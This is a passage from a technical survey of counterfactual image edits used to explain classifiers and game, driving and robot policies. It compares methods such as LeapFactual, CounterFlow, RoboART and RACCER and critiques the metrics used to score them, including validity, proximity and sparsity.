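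The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the judge was trained in a similar way to the imitation that steers the search. SCE, an earlier method that uses the same kind of imitation but trains a diffusion model for each dataset, scored higher on both measures, at 90% and 100%. The pretrained generator is therefore somewhat less reliable on this task, though Zeid and Bender judge its edits about as realistic as those of dataset-specific generators. The method avoids training a generator for each dataset, and it works at higher resolution, on portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, the edits revealed that a classifier had linked blond hair with blue eyes, which a rival method missed at lower resolution. Eye colour is a small detail in a portrait, as a distant traffic light is in a street photograph.

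### Learning a route between classes

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, do without gradients of the classifier or of an imitation. They take a pretrained generator and train a flow in its latent space, which turns random noise into the codes of images from a given class. Training draws a noise vector *z_n* and the code *z_i* of an image that the classifier assigns to class *c*, picks a random point *z_t* on the line between them, and minimises

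$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(z_t, t, c) - (z_i - z_n)\big\|^2$$

Following the learned directions forwards turns noise into a code of class *c*, and following them backwards turns a code into something like noise. Because the network receives the class as an input, the noise vector doesn't need to store it and instead stores what varies within a class, such as a person's handwriting style.

An edit "lifts" the code to noise, conditioned on its current class, then "lands" it back in code space, conditioned on the target class. As an invented example, suppose the code is a single number, and that frames labelled "left" have a mean of −2 and those labelled "right" a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A "left" frame at −2.5 is 0.5 below its mean. Lifting takes it to −0.5, and landing takes it to 1.5, which is 0.5 below the other mean. The edit moves the code by 4, although a classifier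 with its boundary at 0 would have changed its output after a move of 2.5.

The method therefore scales down the movement and repeats it. With a scale of 0.1, each leap in this example moves the code by about 0.32, and the eighth takes it just past the boundary, to 0.07. After each leap, the method decodes the code and runs the classifier on the resulting image, which CSE's search does not do. Once the classifier outputs the target class, lifting and landing use the same class and cancel out, so the code stops moving.

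On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the edits reached the target class, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator. The edits also changed the digits less on all six measures of shape, such as slant and thickness. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Cao and colleagues used a vision-language model in place of a human to label the pictures as smiling or not. Five leaps succeeded for 70.6% of the faces and twenty for 99.3%, while the LPIPS distance from the original rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 between two random faces.

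An optional last phase uses slightly larger steps for landing than for lifting, which pushes the code past the boundary towards typical members of the class. Cao and colleagues show the benefit of this phase with a weak galaxy classifier, trained on a fifth of the data. When they added edits that stop at the boundary to its training set, each labelled with its target class, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7%. Adding edits from the extra phase instead raised it to 82.4%. The classifier had assigned the boundary edits to their target classes, but many evidently did not look like the galaxies they were supposed to be.

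*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) removes the repeated leaps. Its flow starts from the original image instead of noise, works directly on pixels, and receives both the current class and the target class. Training requires pairs of images, so the method draws a batch from each class and pairs every source image with the most similar target image, as measured in the latent space of a pretrained variational autoencoder. The flow learns the direction from one to the other. A second loss rewards the flow if a small step in the predicted direction moves the explained classifier's prediction towards the target class. This loss needs the classifier's gradients, but only during training. After that, an edit takes one pass along the flow and uses neither a decoder nor the classifier.

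The pairing is also all that keeps the edits small, since neither loss penalises distance from the original. Such pairing could suit games, because the most similar frame with a different action may come from only a few steps later. But variational autoencoders tend to omit bullets and balls, so the method might pair frames whose bullets are in different places, and the flow would learn to move bullets unnecessarily.

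Sevellec and colleagues report that the edits match or improve on earlier methods in realism and in reaching the target class, with a fraction of the computation that GANs and diffusion models need. Their examples are handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. They say the one-step estimate that SCE-LITE-HQ borrows from FastDIME already made diffusion edits about 20 times faster, but that a single pass along a flow still takes much less computation.

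| Method | What someone has to train | What the explained model supplies | Work for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE-LITE-HQ | An imitation of the explained model | Output probabilities | A guided pass through the image model, with a decoded picture at every step |
| LeapFactual | A flow in the generator's latent space | The chosen class | 5 to 20 leaps for faces, 250 for galaxies, each with a run of the model |
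| CounterFlow | A flow on whole images | The chosen class, and gradients during training | One pass along the flow |

### From image classes to actions

LeapFactual and CounterFlow could learn from recorded play to edit all the frames of a state together, treating the stacked frames as one image and the policy's action as its class. SCE-LITE-HQ would need a new generator to do this, because Stable Diffusion 3 generates single images. A driving policy that takes a history of frames as input would need a model that generates short videos. Stable Diffusion 3 may also lose small objects in Atari frames, such as bullets, because its encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position of the latent code, which reduces a frame of 80 by 80 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10.

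Having several actions is less of a problem, since LeapFactual and CounterFlow each handled ten classes with one network. On the way from "left" to "shoot", a code may pass through a region where the policy chooses "up", and LeapFactual allows for this by updating the current class after every leap. The flow would still have few examples of rare actions, and Cao and colleagues name imbalanced data as an open problem. LeapFactual's extra phase makes less sense for a policy, because a game frame, unlike a galaxy, has no true class for the edit to match. Pushing the frame further towards a typical "shoot" frame would add features that the policy did not need.

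A planner often receives the car's speed as a separate input, which an image edit can't change. Speed is also tied to the action labels, because frames labelled "stop" in recorded driving mostly show a car that is already slow and close to whatever it stopped for. A flow trained on those labels would learn what slow driving looks like. When editing a frame towards "stop", it might move the car ahead closer even if changing the traffic light would be enough. Conditioning the flow on both the recorded speed and the action would let it learn how "stop" and "go" frames differ at the same speed.

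### Editing a driver's view on request

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Manav Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University used a general image editor to test how a driving planner reacts to changes in the scene. The planner receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route (straight ahead, left or right). It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

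An object detector first lists what is in the photograph. A small vision-language model uses the list and the photograph to propose at most one edit that fits the scene, such as adding a pedestrian where there is a crosswalk. The pipeline accepts only ten kinds of edit, all to traffic lights, pedestrians or stop signs. A diffusion editor then makes the edit, and the planner runs again with the same motion history and route, so any difference in its path comes from the edit. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 received an edit. The most common were turning a green light red (193), adding a pedestrian (145) and turning a red light green (95). Another 46 scenes received a new stop sign.

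To see what the edits change inside the planner, Gagvani and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the planner's last internal vector as 384 numbers, called features, of which at most 24 are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable. In one scene, turning the light from green to red strongly shifted a small set of features, and the planner's path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign produced a different pattern of shifts and shortened the path.

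The evidence across all the scenes is weaker. For red lights, new stop signs and new pedestrians, the researchers compared how much each of the most responsive features changed with how braking changed when they raised that feature directly. If a feature rises when a light turns red, raising it should make the car brake. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the image accounts for only about 3% of the variation in braking. Single features can control braking well, since raising the best one increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations, with an increase in every scene tested. But the features that react to a red light or a stop sign mostly don't control braking.

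One reason may be that the features depend little on the picture. In a separate test, the researchers combined 9,000 photographs with different routes and motion histories. The picture, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features, and route and motion history accounted for the rest.

Holding the motion history fixed isolates the effect of the image, but it can create situations absent from the planner's training data. For example, the editor might put a pedestrian just in front of a car whose history shows steady driving. In real recordings the driver would usually have slowed down by then, so the planner's reaction may reflect the odd combination as much as the pedestrian. The planner's output also never moves the car, as in the tests of STEEX.

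One of the three pipeline failures that the paper lists may be a finding about the planner. The editor added a clear stop sign to the scene, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. Gagvani and colleagues count this as an edit without effect, and cite such cases as a reason to concentrate on edits that should make the car stop, where the link between the edit and the path is strongest. But a visible stop sign that the planner barely responds to is the most important result for anyone checking whether it obeys stop signs. The paper also averages the feature shifts over "successful" edits, and if that leaves out edits like this one, the averages overstate how well the planner responds.

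### Predicting how often a robot will fail

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use edited images to estimate a policy's success rate instead of explaining single actions. They test their method, RoboART, on a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations and receives images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. They chose twelve changes to the scene: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. For each change, they used the image editor Imagen 3 to make 100 edited observations from the start of an episode.

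RoboART does not compare the policy's actions on these pictures. It takes the policy's internal vector for each edited observation and measures its average distance from the most similar vectors in ordinary training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the observation counts as an anomaly. The threshold depends on how well the policy normally does. Both policies in the study succeed about 65% of the time, so the threshold is set where about 35% of ordinary observations exceed it. The predicted success rate is then

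$$R_{\text{predicted}} = 1 - \frac{\text{edited observations above the threshold}}{\text{all edited observations}}$$

If 80 of the 100 observations with blue light exceed the threshold, RoboART predicts a success rate of 20%. The formula assumes that the failure rate rises in fixed proportion to the share of unfamiliar scenes, which only real trials can test.

Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 such trials. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would do much more harm. Over all twelve changes, its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

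The researchers describe an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials per condition. That is generous, since chance alone would put a measured rate off by at most about 9 points on average. The 10-point error is close to that limit, but the 19-point error is about twice as large. The results also depend on settings, such as how many similar vectors to compare with. Across the settings they tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the first policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the second, and the reported values are near the top of both ranges. Someone without real trials could not know which settings to choose.

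The predictions were still useful for choosing which data to collect. The researchers recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, which were blue light, a blue table and the changed table height. After further training on these demonstrations, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under other light and table colours that the new demonstrations did not cover.

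### Finding a change and testing one

A search starts from the target action and looks for any change that produces it, so it can find a cause that nobody suspected. STEEX, for example, found green gleams on a facade, which no one would have thought to request from an editor. A prompted edit can only test changes that someone has listed, and the lists here are short, with ten kinds of change for the planner and twelve for the robot.

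Prompted edits are also not minimal. An editor adds a whole pedestrian or none, and sets the pedestrian's size, clothes and position. If the car stops, a viewer learns that this pedestrian was enough to stop it, but not whether one on the pavement would have been. A user could request pedestrians at different distances, but the editor does not measure distance and may place a pedestrian requested "ten metres ahead" at any distance.

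In return, the editor never receives the policy's gradients or outputs, so it cannot learn to add a faint pattern that flips the action. The method also needs no training and works with any policy that can be rerun. Failed edits are easier to interpret too. If adding a realistic red light leaves the path unchanged, the planner has ignored the light, whereas a search that finds no edit that changes the action may have used too weak a generator or stopped too early.

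A search on a few photographs can suggest a cause, and prompted edits can then test it on hundreds of others, much as GIFT does for a classifier.

### What else the editor changes

An editor may change more than the prompt asks for. In one of the driving scenes, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted parked cars. If the path changes in such a scene, the cause could be the sign or the missing cars.

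Gagvani and colleagues try to prevent this before the editor generates an image, by limiting the permitted edits and writing instructions that discourage unrelated changes. Their four-stage pipeline does not check the finished image. In RoboART, the editor generates four versions of each image, and a vision-language model critic compares them with the original and either picks the best or rejects all four.

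The critic receives only a short form of the instruction, because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits. The full instruction also tells the editor to preserve the objects and the composition, while the short one names only the change, such as a new colour for the mat under the objects. The critic might therefore accept a picture with the right mat colour but a missing toy. It also can't make up for the editor's limitations. Lighting edits leave the shadows unchanged, and because the editor handles the two cameras separately, a new object can have one shape from above and another from the wrist. For the table height, the researchers zoomed in on the table instead, but their published prompt for this edit also recolours the mat. Unless the mat also had a new colour in the real trials, the prediction combines the effects of two changes.

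At each step, SCE-LITE-HQ compares the estimated image with the original to build a mask, then restores the original's latent code wherever the difference is below a threshold. This removes faint changes across the image, but it would not restore a deleted car, because the image differs strongly from the original there.

When a prompted editor adds a stop sign to a photograph, one could cut out the sign, paste it into the original and rerun the planner, so that every pixel outside the pasted area comes from the original. This works less well for changing the colour of a traffic light on a wet night, because its reflection on the road would keep the old colour. Another control is to ask the editor for a change that should not matter, such as a new colour for a car parked far from the route, and measure how far the planned path moves. If the stop sign moves the path no further than this baseline,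 it has had no measurable effect.

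## Measuring an edit by proximity, sparsity and validity

Papers that propose an editing method usually print a table of how often its edits change the action and how little they change the picture. For policies, most of these tables follow the definitions of Huber and colleagues. They feed *N* edits back to the policy and count the number *N_T* for which it chooses the target action:

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N}$$

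Two other measures compare a frame *s* with its edited version *s′*:

$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\|s - s'\|_1}{255\,S} \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|s - s'\|_0}{S}$$

Here *S* is the number of values in the frame, which for a colour image is three times the number of pixels, and 255 is the most that one value can change. Proximity uses the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the L1 norm), and sparsity uses the number of values that changed (the L0 norm). Both equal 1 for an unchanged frame. Some later papers use "sparsity" for the share of values that changed, so lower is better. The fourth measure, generation time, is how long a trained generator takes to produce one edit.

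LPIPS and FID, the two measures used on the street scenes, rely on a neural network trained on photographs. LPIPS compares the network's activations for an original and its edit, while FID compares the average and spread of the activations for all the edits with those for a set of real images. FID doesn't compare each edit with its query state, so a method that returned a random recorded frame for every query would score almost perfectly. That method would score poorly on LPIPS, because a random frame usually looks quite different from the query. Both measures are less reliable for Atari frames, which don't look like photographs.

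### Scoring one frame by hand

Take a colour frame of 176 by 176 pixels, or 92,928 values. A ghost in it is a square of 10 by 10 pixels that differs from the background by 150 levels in each colour channel. Erasing the ghost changes 300 values by 150 each, a total of 45,000. The largest possible total is 255 × 92,928, or about 23.7 million, so the proximity is 1 − 45,000/23,696,640 = 0.9981. Other edits to the same frame score as follows:

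| Edit | Average change per value | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 levels | 1 | 1 |
| Erase a bullet of 2 by 8 pixels | 0.08 levels | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Erase the ghost | 0.48 levels | 0.9981 | 0.9968 |
| Move the ghost to another corridor | 0.97 levels | 0.9962 | 0.9935 |
| Change every value by one level | 1 level | 0.9961 | 0 |

The first row has the best proximity and sparsity scores but explains nothing, because the policy still chooses its original action. Its validity is therefore 0, and the other two measures mean little without validity.

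The change in the last row is invisible to a viewer, yet its proximity is practically the same as that of moving the ghost. Sparsity separates these two edits but gives the invisible one the worst possible score. A network that redraws every pixel is easily off by one level, so a sparsity near 0 may mean that the edit altered the whole scene or that it made no visible difference. Counting only changes of more than, say, 10 levels would raise the last row's sparsity to 1 and leave the other rows as they are. The plain count should still appear next to the thresholded one, because a threshold also hides the faint patterns that can fool a policy.

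Moving the ghost clear of its old position counts as twice as large an edit as erasing it, because pixels change both where it was and where it now is. A shift of 5 pixels, which leaves the ghost overlapping its old position, counts the same as erasing it. Shifts of 10 and 100 pixels count the same as each other, although the first may leave the ghost beside Ms. Pac-Man and the second may take it across the maze. A search for the edits that score best on these measures will therefore tend to delete ghosts rather than move them, even though the game moves ghosts all the time and seldom removes them.

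Small objects have very little effect on proximity. This helps when an edit removes a decisive bullet, but a generator can also lose a bullet by accident while moving something else, such as a ghost. Losing the bullet lowers proximity by 0.0003, too little to show in the three decimals that papers usually report. A viewer may then attribute the change of action to the ghost when the missing bullet caused it.

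### GANterfactual-RL and CSE

Huber and colleagues scored GANterfactual-RL and CSE on three Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents, one of which is flawed because it cannot see its own laser cannon.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, CSE | Proximity, GANterfactual-RL | Proximity, CSE | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, blue ghosts | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
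| Pac-Man, power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, fear of ghosts | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The validity gap is too large to come from sampling error. The Space Invaders test set has 500 states for each of six actions, so sampling error would change a validity of 0.70 by less than two percentage points either way.

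Every proximity score is at least 0.992, close to the maximum of 1. On the 255-level scale, a proximity of 0.997 means an average change of about 0.8 levels per value, and 0.992 means about 2.0. For the blue-ghost agent, the standard deviation between edits is 0.001 for GANterfactual-RL and 0.002 for CSE, so the 0.005 gap between the methods is a real difference in how much they change a frame.

The proximity gap between CSE and GANterfactual-RL amounts to about 118,000 levels over a frame of 92,928 values. That total could mean that CSE erased two or three more ghosts of the kind in the example above, or that it altered every value by an extra 1.3 levels, which no one would notice. Sparsity helps a little in telling these apart. GANterfactual-RL changed 27% of the values and CSE changed 67%, so with both methods a changed value moved by about 3 levels on average. CSE's lower proximity therefore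 comes mostly from changing more of the frame. But both averages combine a few large changes with many tiny ones, and only the large ones matter to a viewer.

Scores should not be compared across games. Space Invaders has a plain black background that a generator can reproduce exactly, which probably explains why even CSE reaches a sparsity of 0.94 there.

Proximity and sparsity can also be computed for failed edits. Huber and colleagues mention no restriction to successful edits, so their averages presumably include the 30% to 54% of GANterfactual-RL's edits that did not produce the target action, and the 72% to 83% of CSE's. Including failures can favour a method that leaves frames unchanged. Suppose two generators each receive 100 query states, and every successful edit by either has a proximity of 0.996. The first succeeds 100 times. The second succeeds 50 times and returns the other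 50 frames unchanged, which raises its average proximity to 0.998 even though its successful edits are just as large.

Averaging over successful edits alone removes this advantage, but it makes a method that succeeds only on easy states, where a small change is enough, look better than one that also succeeds on hard ones. Comparing two methods on the states where both succeeded avoids both problems.

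### SAFE-RL's benchmark

Samadi and colleagues compared all three GAN-based methods in two driving simulations and three Atari games, using agents trained with three algorithms in each. The figures below are averages over the three agents.

| Environment | Validity, CSE | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, SAFE-RL | Pixels changed, CSE | Pixels changed, GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed, SAFE-RL |
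|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 90% | 76% | over 99% | 92% | 71% | 53% |
| Roundabout | did not converge | 61% | 87% | did not converge | 100% | 47% |
| Pong | 86% | 73% | 98% | 93% | 73% | 58% |
| Space Invaders | 90% | 33% | 50% | 63% | 22% | 17% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92% | 34% | 41% | 92% | 73% | 56% |

SAFE-RL changes the fewest pixels in every environment and has the highest validity in three of them. In Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, at least half of its edits are invalid, even though its training loss includes the policy.

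The validity scores in the first column are the most surprising. CSE scored 17% to 28% in the tests of Huber and colleagues but 71% to 100% here, depending on the agent and environment. Samadi and colleagues found that its edits for the last two games kept showing the same scenes. A generator that returns the same image whenever the target action is the same will pass the validity test nearly every time. The pixel measures do detect this. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the average change was 16.4 for CSE, 4.2 for GANterfactual-RL and 1.7 for SAFE-RL. The LPIPS scores of the first two were nearly equal, at 0.120 and 0.114.

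Samadi and colleagues retrained both baselines on their own agents and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They gave GANterfactual-RL the same training settings as SAFE-RL, and for CSE they tried two sizes for each of its three latent vectors. This is much better than copying scores from earlier papers, but the comparison was still uneven because only SAFE-RL received saliency maps and trained on the policy's output. In describing the datasets, they also do not mention removing duplicates or balancing the actions, steps that had raised GANterfactual-RL's scores in its original test.

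CSE may have had an advantage on validity. Samadi and colleagues write that its users cannot specify the alternative action, although its search takes a target action as an input. If they counted any change of action as a success for CSE, it faced an easier test than the other two methods.

One set of numbers in the benchmark is probably wrong. For the first roundabout agent, the average change across all pixels was 0.014 for GANterfactual-RL and 0.892 for SAFE-RL. The paper does not give the unit. If it is levels out of 255, the changes to a 448 by 448 image add up to about 2,800 levels, enough to alter 28 pixels by 100 levels each. But the paper describes cars that fade or move off the road in these edits, which takes many more pixels, and the LPIPS distance from the originals is much larger for GANterfactual-RL than for SAFE-RL (0.150 against 0.017). Perhaps the 0.014 is on a scale from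 0 to 1, which would make it 3.6 levels. GANterfactual-RL would then come second on proximity here, as it does in most of the other environments.

### Closeness as the number of steps

All these measures treat a state as a picture. In a maze, moving the character to the other side of a wall changes few pixels, but the character may need dozens of steps to get there. Conversely, if four ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man each move by more than their own width, the example frame's proximity drops to 0.981, worse than any average in Huber and colleagues' table. Yet the game reaches that state by itself within moments.

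In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that proximity for a policy must include time, because a state that resembles the query but lies many steps away may be useless to the person asking. They also point out that the rules of a game fix some features, such as the position of a goal, and that a state reached through the game's actions respects those rules automatically. They find no agreed way to measure proximity even for classifiers, which makes published methods hard to compare.

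Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, turned this argument into a method. RACCER does not draw anything. It looks for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the query state to a state where the agent chooses the target action, and scores each sequence on three properties:

$$R = \text{len}(A) \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} p(a) \qquad U = 1 - P[\pi(s') = a']$$

Reachability, *R*, is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *F* is low if the agent would probably have taken those actions itself. The paper calls *F* fidelity, but it doesn't measure realism. The probabilities *p(a)* come from the agent's estimates of future reward. *U* matters in environments where chance plays a part. RACCER replays the sequence ten times and counts how often the agent chooses the target action at the end, and *U* is lower when the agent does so more often. Lower is better for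 all three properties, and the loss is their weighted sum.

The search builds a tree with the query state at its root. In each of 300 rounds, it walks down from the root, choosing at every node between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried. At the end of the walk, it tries every available action, scores the new states and passes the scores back up the tree. Finally, it returns the best state in which the agent chooses the target action. The signs are worth checking in any reimplementation, because the paper lists all three weights as −1 but selects the state with the lowest loss, and together these would favour long detours.

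Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two small grid worlds. In Stochastic GridWorld, the agent must shoot a dragon, and trees and walls that block the line of fire can grow back after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid where icy squares may leave it stuck in place.

| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
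|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that got an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Validity of the answers | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Proximity | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reachability (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In GridWorld, the methods have similar proximity scores, but their reachability scores are at opposite ends of the scale. If Gajcin and Dusparic rescaled by their limit of 20 actions, RACCER's states are fewer than three actions away on average. To score GANterfactual-RL, they built a tree from each query state and searched it for the edited state. If the state was missing, they assigned the worst value, 1, on all three properties. Almost none of GANterfactual-RL's edits appeared in the trees, so its scores of about 1 for *F* and *U* repeat the reachability result. A missing edit might be impossible, or it might be beyond the part of the game the tree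 covered.

The Frozen Lake result also shows how much the definition of realism matters. All of GANterfactual-RL's edits there counted as realistic, because the test required only an agent and a goal in the grid. Yet practically none of them appeared in the search trees, probably because the generator rearranged the ice, which the agent can never do.

RACCER's validity is 1.00 because its last step discards every failure. If unanswered queries count as failures, RACCER still outperforms GANterfactual-RL, but by a smaller margin. It succeeds on 75% of the GridWorld queries and 81% of the Frozen Lake queries, compared with 58% and 46% for GANterfactual-RL. When Gajcin and Dusparic repeated the test with agents that had trained for a tenth of the time, RACCER answered only 44% of the Frozen Lake queries, while its validity stayed at 1.00. Not every unanswered query reflects a flaw in RACCER,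 because in 80 of the 123 GridWorld cases without an answer, a well-trained agent would never play the target action.

Whether fewer steps make a better explanation depends on what the viewer wants to know. Someone who wants the agent to act differently, such as a player giving it instructions, needs a state that the game can reach, while someone who wants to know what caused the action needs a state in which little else has changed. In the Pac-Man detour, erasing the ghost isolates the cause, but no short sequence of moves does that. In the nearest reachable state, the ghost has moved away, but Pac-Man also stands somewhere else and some pills are gone, and any of these changes could be why the agent now heads for the corner. Because *F* is lowest for actions the agent would take anyway, RACCER may also return a moment from the agent's own near future. Gajcin and Dusparic accept part of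 this by calling their explanations "prefactual", meaning they describe what could still happen.

RACCER also needs an environment where it can try actions, so it can't be used on a set of recorded street photographs. The search is possible in principle in an Atari emulator, which can save and restore a game, though the search tree grows quickly over hundreds of steps.

### Proposals from 2026

The bike-sharing study by Gajcin and colleagues also measures coverage (the share of queries that get an answer), training time, obedience to the rules of the environment, and diversity. It compares GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER. One uses the tree search. RACCER-Advance replaces the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for different actions that would have led the agent to decide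 otherwise now, which is closer to the usual meaning of "counterfactual".

Proximity again did not distinguish the four methods, which all scored between 0.557 and 0.567. The study's text ranks the tree search slightly ahead on this measure, but its table ranks that method last. The methods differed more in the share of features they changed, which was 69% for GANterfactual-RL and 31% for the tree search.

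Generation time doesn't include training time. In the study, GANterfactual-RL needs less than a millisecond per edit, but only after about 50,000 seconds of training. RACCER-Advance needs no training but takes 35 seconds per explanation. GANterfactual-RL takes less time overall only after about 1,400 explanations, so RACCER-Advance is faster for a developer who wants to understand ten strange decisions. But 35 seconds is too long for anyone who needs an answer while the system is running.

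Zeid and Bender score image classifiers with measures that Bender and colleagues proposed in the same year. One, the non-adversarial rate, is the share of successful edits that also change the smoothed test classifier from their SCE-LITE-HQ experiments. Three others use the difference Δ between the encoded original and the encoded edit, or the accuracy of the classifier after further training:

$$\text{Sparsity}_{latent} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|} \qquad \text{Diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) \qquad \text{Gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{after} - \text{Acc}_{before}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{before}}$$

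Latent sparsity gives an unchanged image no score, because the calculation becomes 0 divided by 0. However, it measures only how concentrated a change is, not how large. If an encoding has four numbers, changing one of them scores 0.75 whether it changes by 1 or by 10. On the two standard face tasks, all five methods scored between 71% and 73%, so the scores are close together, as they are for proximity.

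Diversity measures how much two edits of the same image differ. It would suit policies, since an agent may turn left for more than one reason, but noise also scores well. The search along the classifier's raw gradients scored 75.5% on diversity, against 62.4% for SCE-LITE-HQ, even though most of its edits failed to change the test classifier's prediction.

Gain measures how much the edits help repair the model. If fine-tuning on them raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because a fifth of the errors are gone. On face images in which blond hair appeared mostly on women, the diffusion method DiME had the highest gain of five methods, 21.7%, but the lowest non-adversarial rate, 19%. The SCE method had a non-adversarial rate of 99% and a gain of 15%. Gain is difficult to apply to an agent that learns from reward, because nobody has a list of correct actions for the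 edited states.

### A procedure for reporting scores

The following steps need little beyond the policy and the edits, and would make published scores easier to compare.

1. Choose the query states and target actions before running any method. Take the test states from games that the generator did not train on, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a random split puts close copies of the test frames into the training data.
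2. Run the policy on each unedited state in the format that the edit will have, and set aside the states where the action already differs from the original one.
3. Divide the number of successful edits by the number of remaining queries, and count a missing edit as a failure. Give the result for each target action separately, since an average can hide an action that the method never produces.
4. Report proximity and sparsity for successful edits only, on the states where every compared method succeeded. State the average change in levels out of 255, and give sparsity with and without a threshold for visible changes.
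5. Score a simple rival, the recorded state closest to the query for which the policy already chooses the target action. A generator whose edits are further away than that has little to offer.
6. If a simulator is available, report the number of steps to each edited state, and list the states that the search did not find as a separate count.
7. State the training time, the time per edit and the number of edits at which the method becomes faster than a search that needs no training.

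## Realistic pictures versus faithfulness to the policy

An edit can score well on validity, proximity and sparsity and still mislead the viewer, so realism and faithfulness matter too. Realism, which some papers call fidelity, is how much the edited frame looks like one that could occur in the game or on the road. Faithfulness is how well the edit shows what the policy responds to, rather than what the generator happens to draw. Methods that improve one often worsen the other.

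CSE's edits to Space Invaders frames look fairly real but mostly fail to change the agent's action as intended. People who rated such frames judged them, on average, more than half real. But when Huber and colleagues gave CSE's edits to the agent they were meant to explain, it chose the target action for only 18% of them, about the rate expected from picking among the six actions at random. Someone who sees a plausible edited frame with one alien missing might therefore conclude that the alien caused the agent's move, when the agent would have done the same without it.

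The snow-speckled frames from the Contrastive Explanation Method have the opposite fault, because its search adds whatever pixels change the action. Olson and colleagues had a related reason for not scoring their own edits by the probability of the target action. That probability can be high for obviously fake frames and for adversarial examples, whose changes people can't see.

### Why the two aims pull apart

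Researchers disagree about what adversarial patterns are, and the answer affects how much a realistic generator leaves out. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the competing accounts. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) argued that the patterns lie in regions of very low probability, so they appear in neither the training nor the test data. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the patterns are features of ordinary data that people overlook but that help predict the label.

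On the first account, a realistic generator loses little, because a pattern that never occurs in play cannot have caused any of the agent's actions. On the second account, a policy may use a faint texture that is present in ordinary frames. An edit that changes this texture is then faithful to the policy, though it looks like noise. A generator will probably leave such a texture out. The clipped loss that keeps bullets in CSE's pictures does not penalize the generator for omitting patterns fainter than about two brightness levels out of 255.

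Generators also add changes that the policy ignores. Suppose a Pac-Man agent responds only to ghosts, but because of its usual route, a pill in one corner is still there in 70% of the frames in which the agent goes right and 30% of those in which it goes left. Because the pill helps to predict the action, CSE's encoder drops it, and the generator has to draw it from the action probabilities alone. The generator minimizes squared error by drawing the average, which is 70% of full brightness for "right" and 30% for "left". An edit from "left" to "right" therefore brightens the pill, and a viewer may conclude that the agent is trying to eat it.

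A similar change appeared in Pong, where Samadi and colleagues found that a CSE edit altered the on-screen score from 7–0 to 7–1. They call the change unrelated to the action, which is likely but hard to confirm from the picture, because some agents respond to the score display.

### Turning one weight up and down

CSE's weight *λ* controls the trade-off by setting how much information about the action the encoder removes. In an appendix, Olson and colleagues vary *λ* for a Space Invaders frame in which the agent chose "move left and shoot" and the target action was "fire". At low *λ*, the edited frame is nearly indistinguishable from the original. As *λ* rises, more of the frame changes, and at high values the picture becomes distorted because the encoder has discarded information the generator needs to place objects correctly.

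Olson and colleagues settled on a weight of 50 for most agents, judging the results by eye. They think a non-expert could do the same, because a fairly wide range of values gives good pictures. But looking at the frames only tests their realism, not whether a weight of 50 changes the agent's action more often than 20 or 100. Running the policy on a few hundred edits at each value would measure this, and would take little time compared with training the networks.

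The setting was 100 for one agent, which could not see its own ship, to make the changes easy to see. The normal agent had a different setting, so part of any difference in the size of the two agents' edits comes from the setting rather than the agents.

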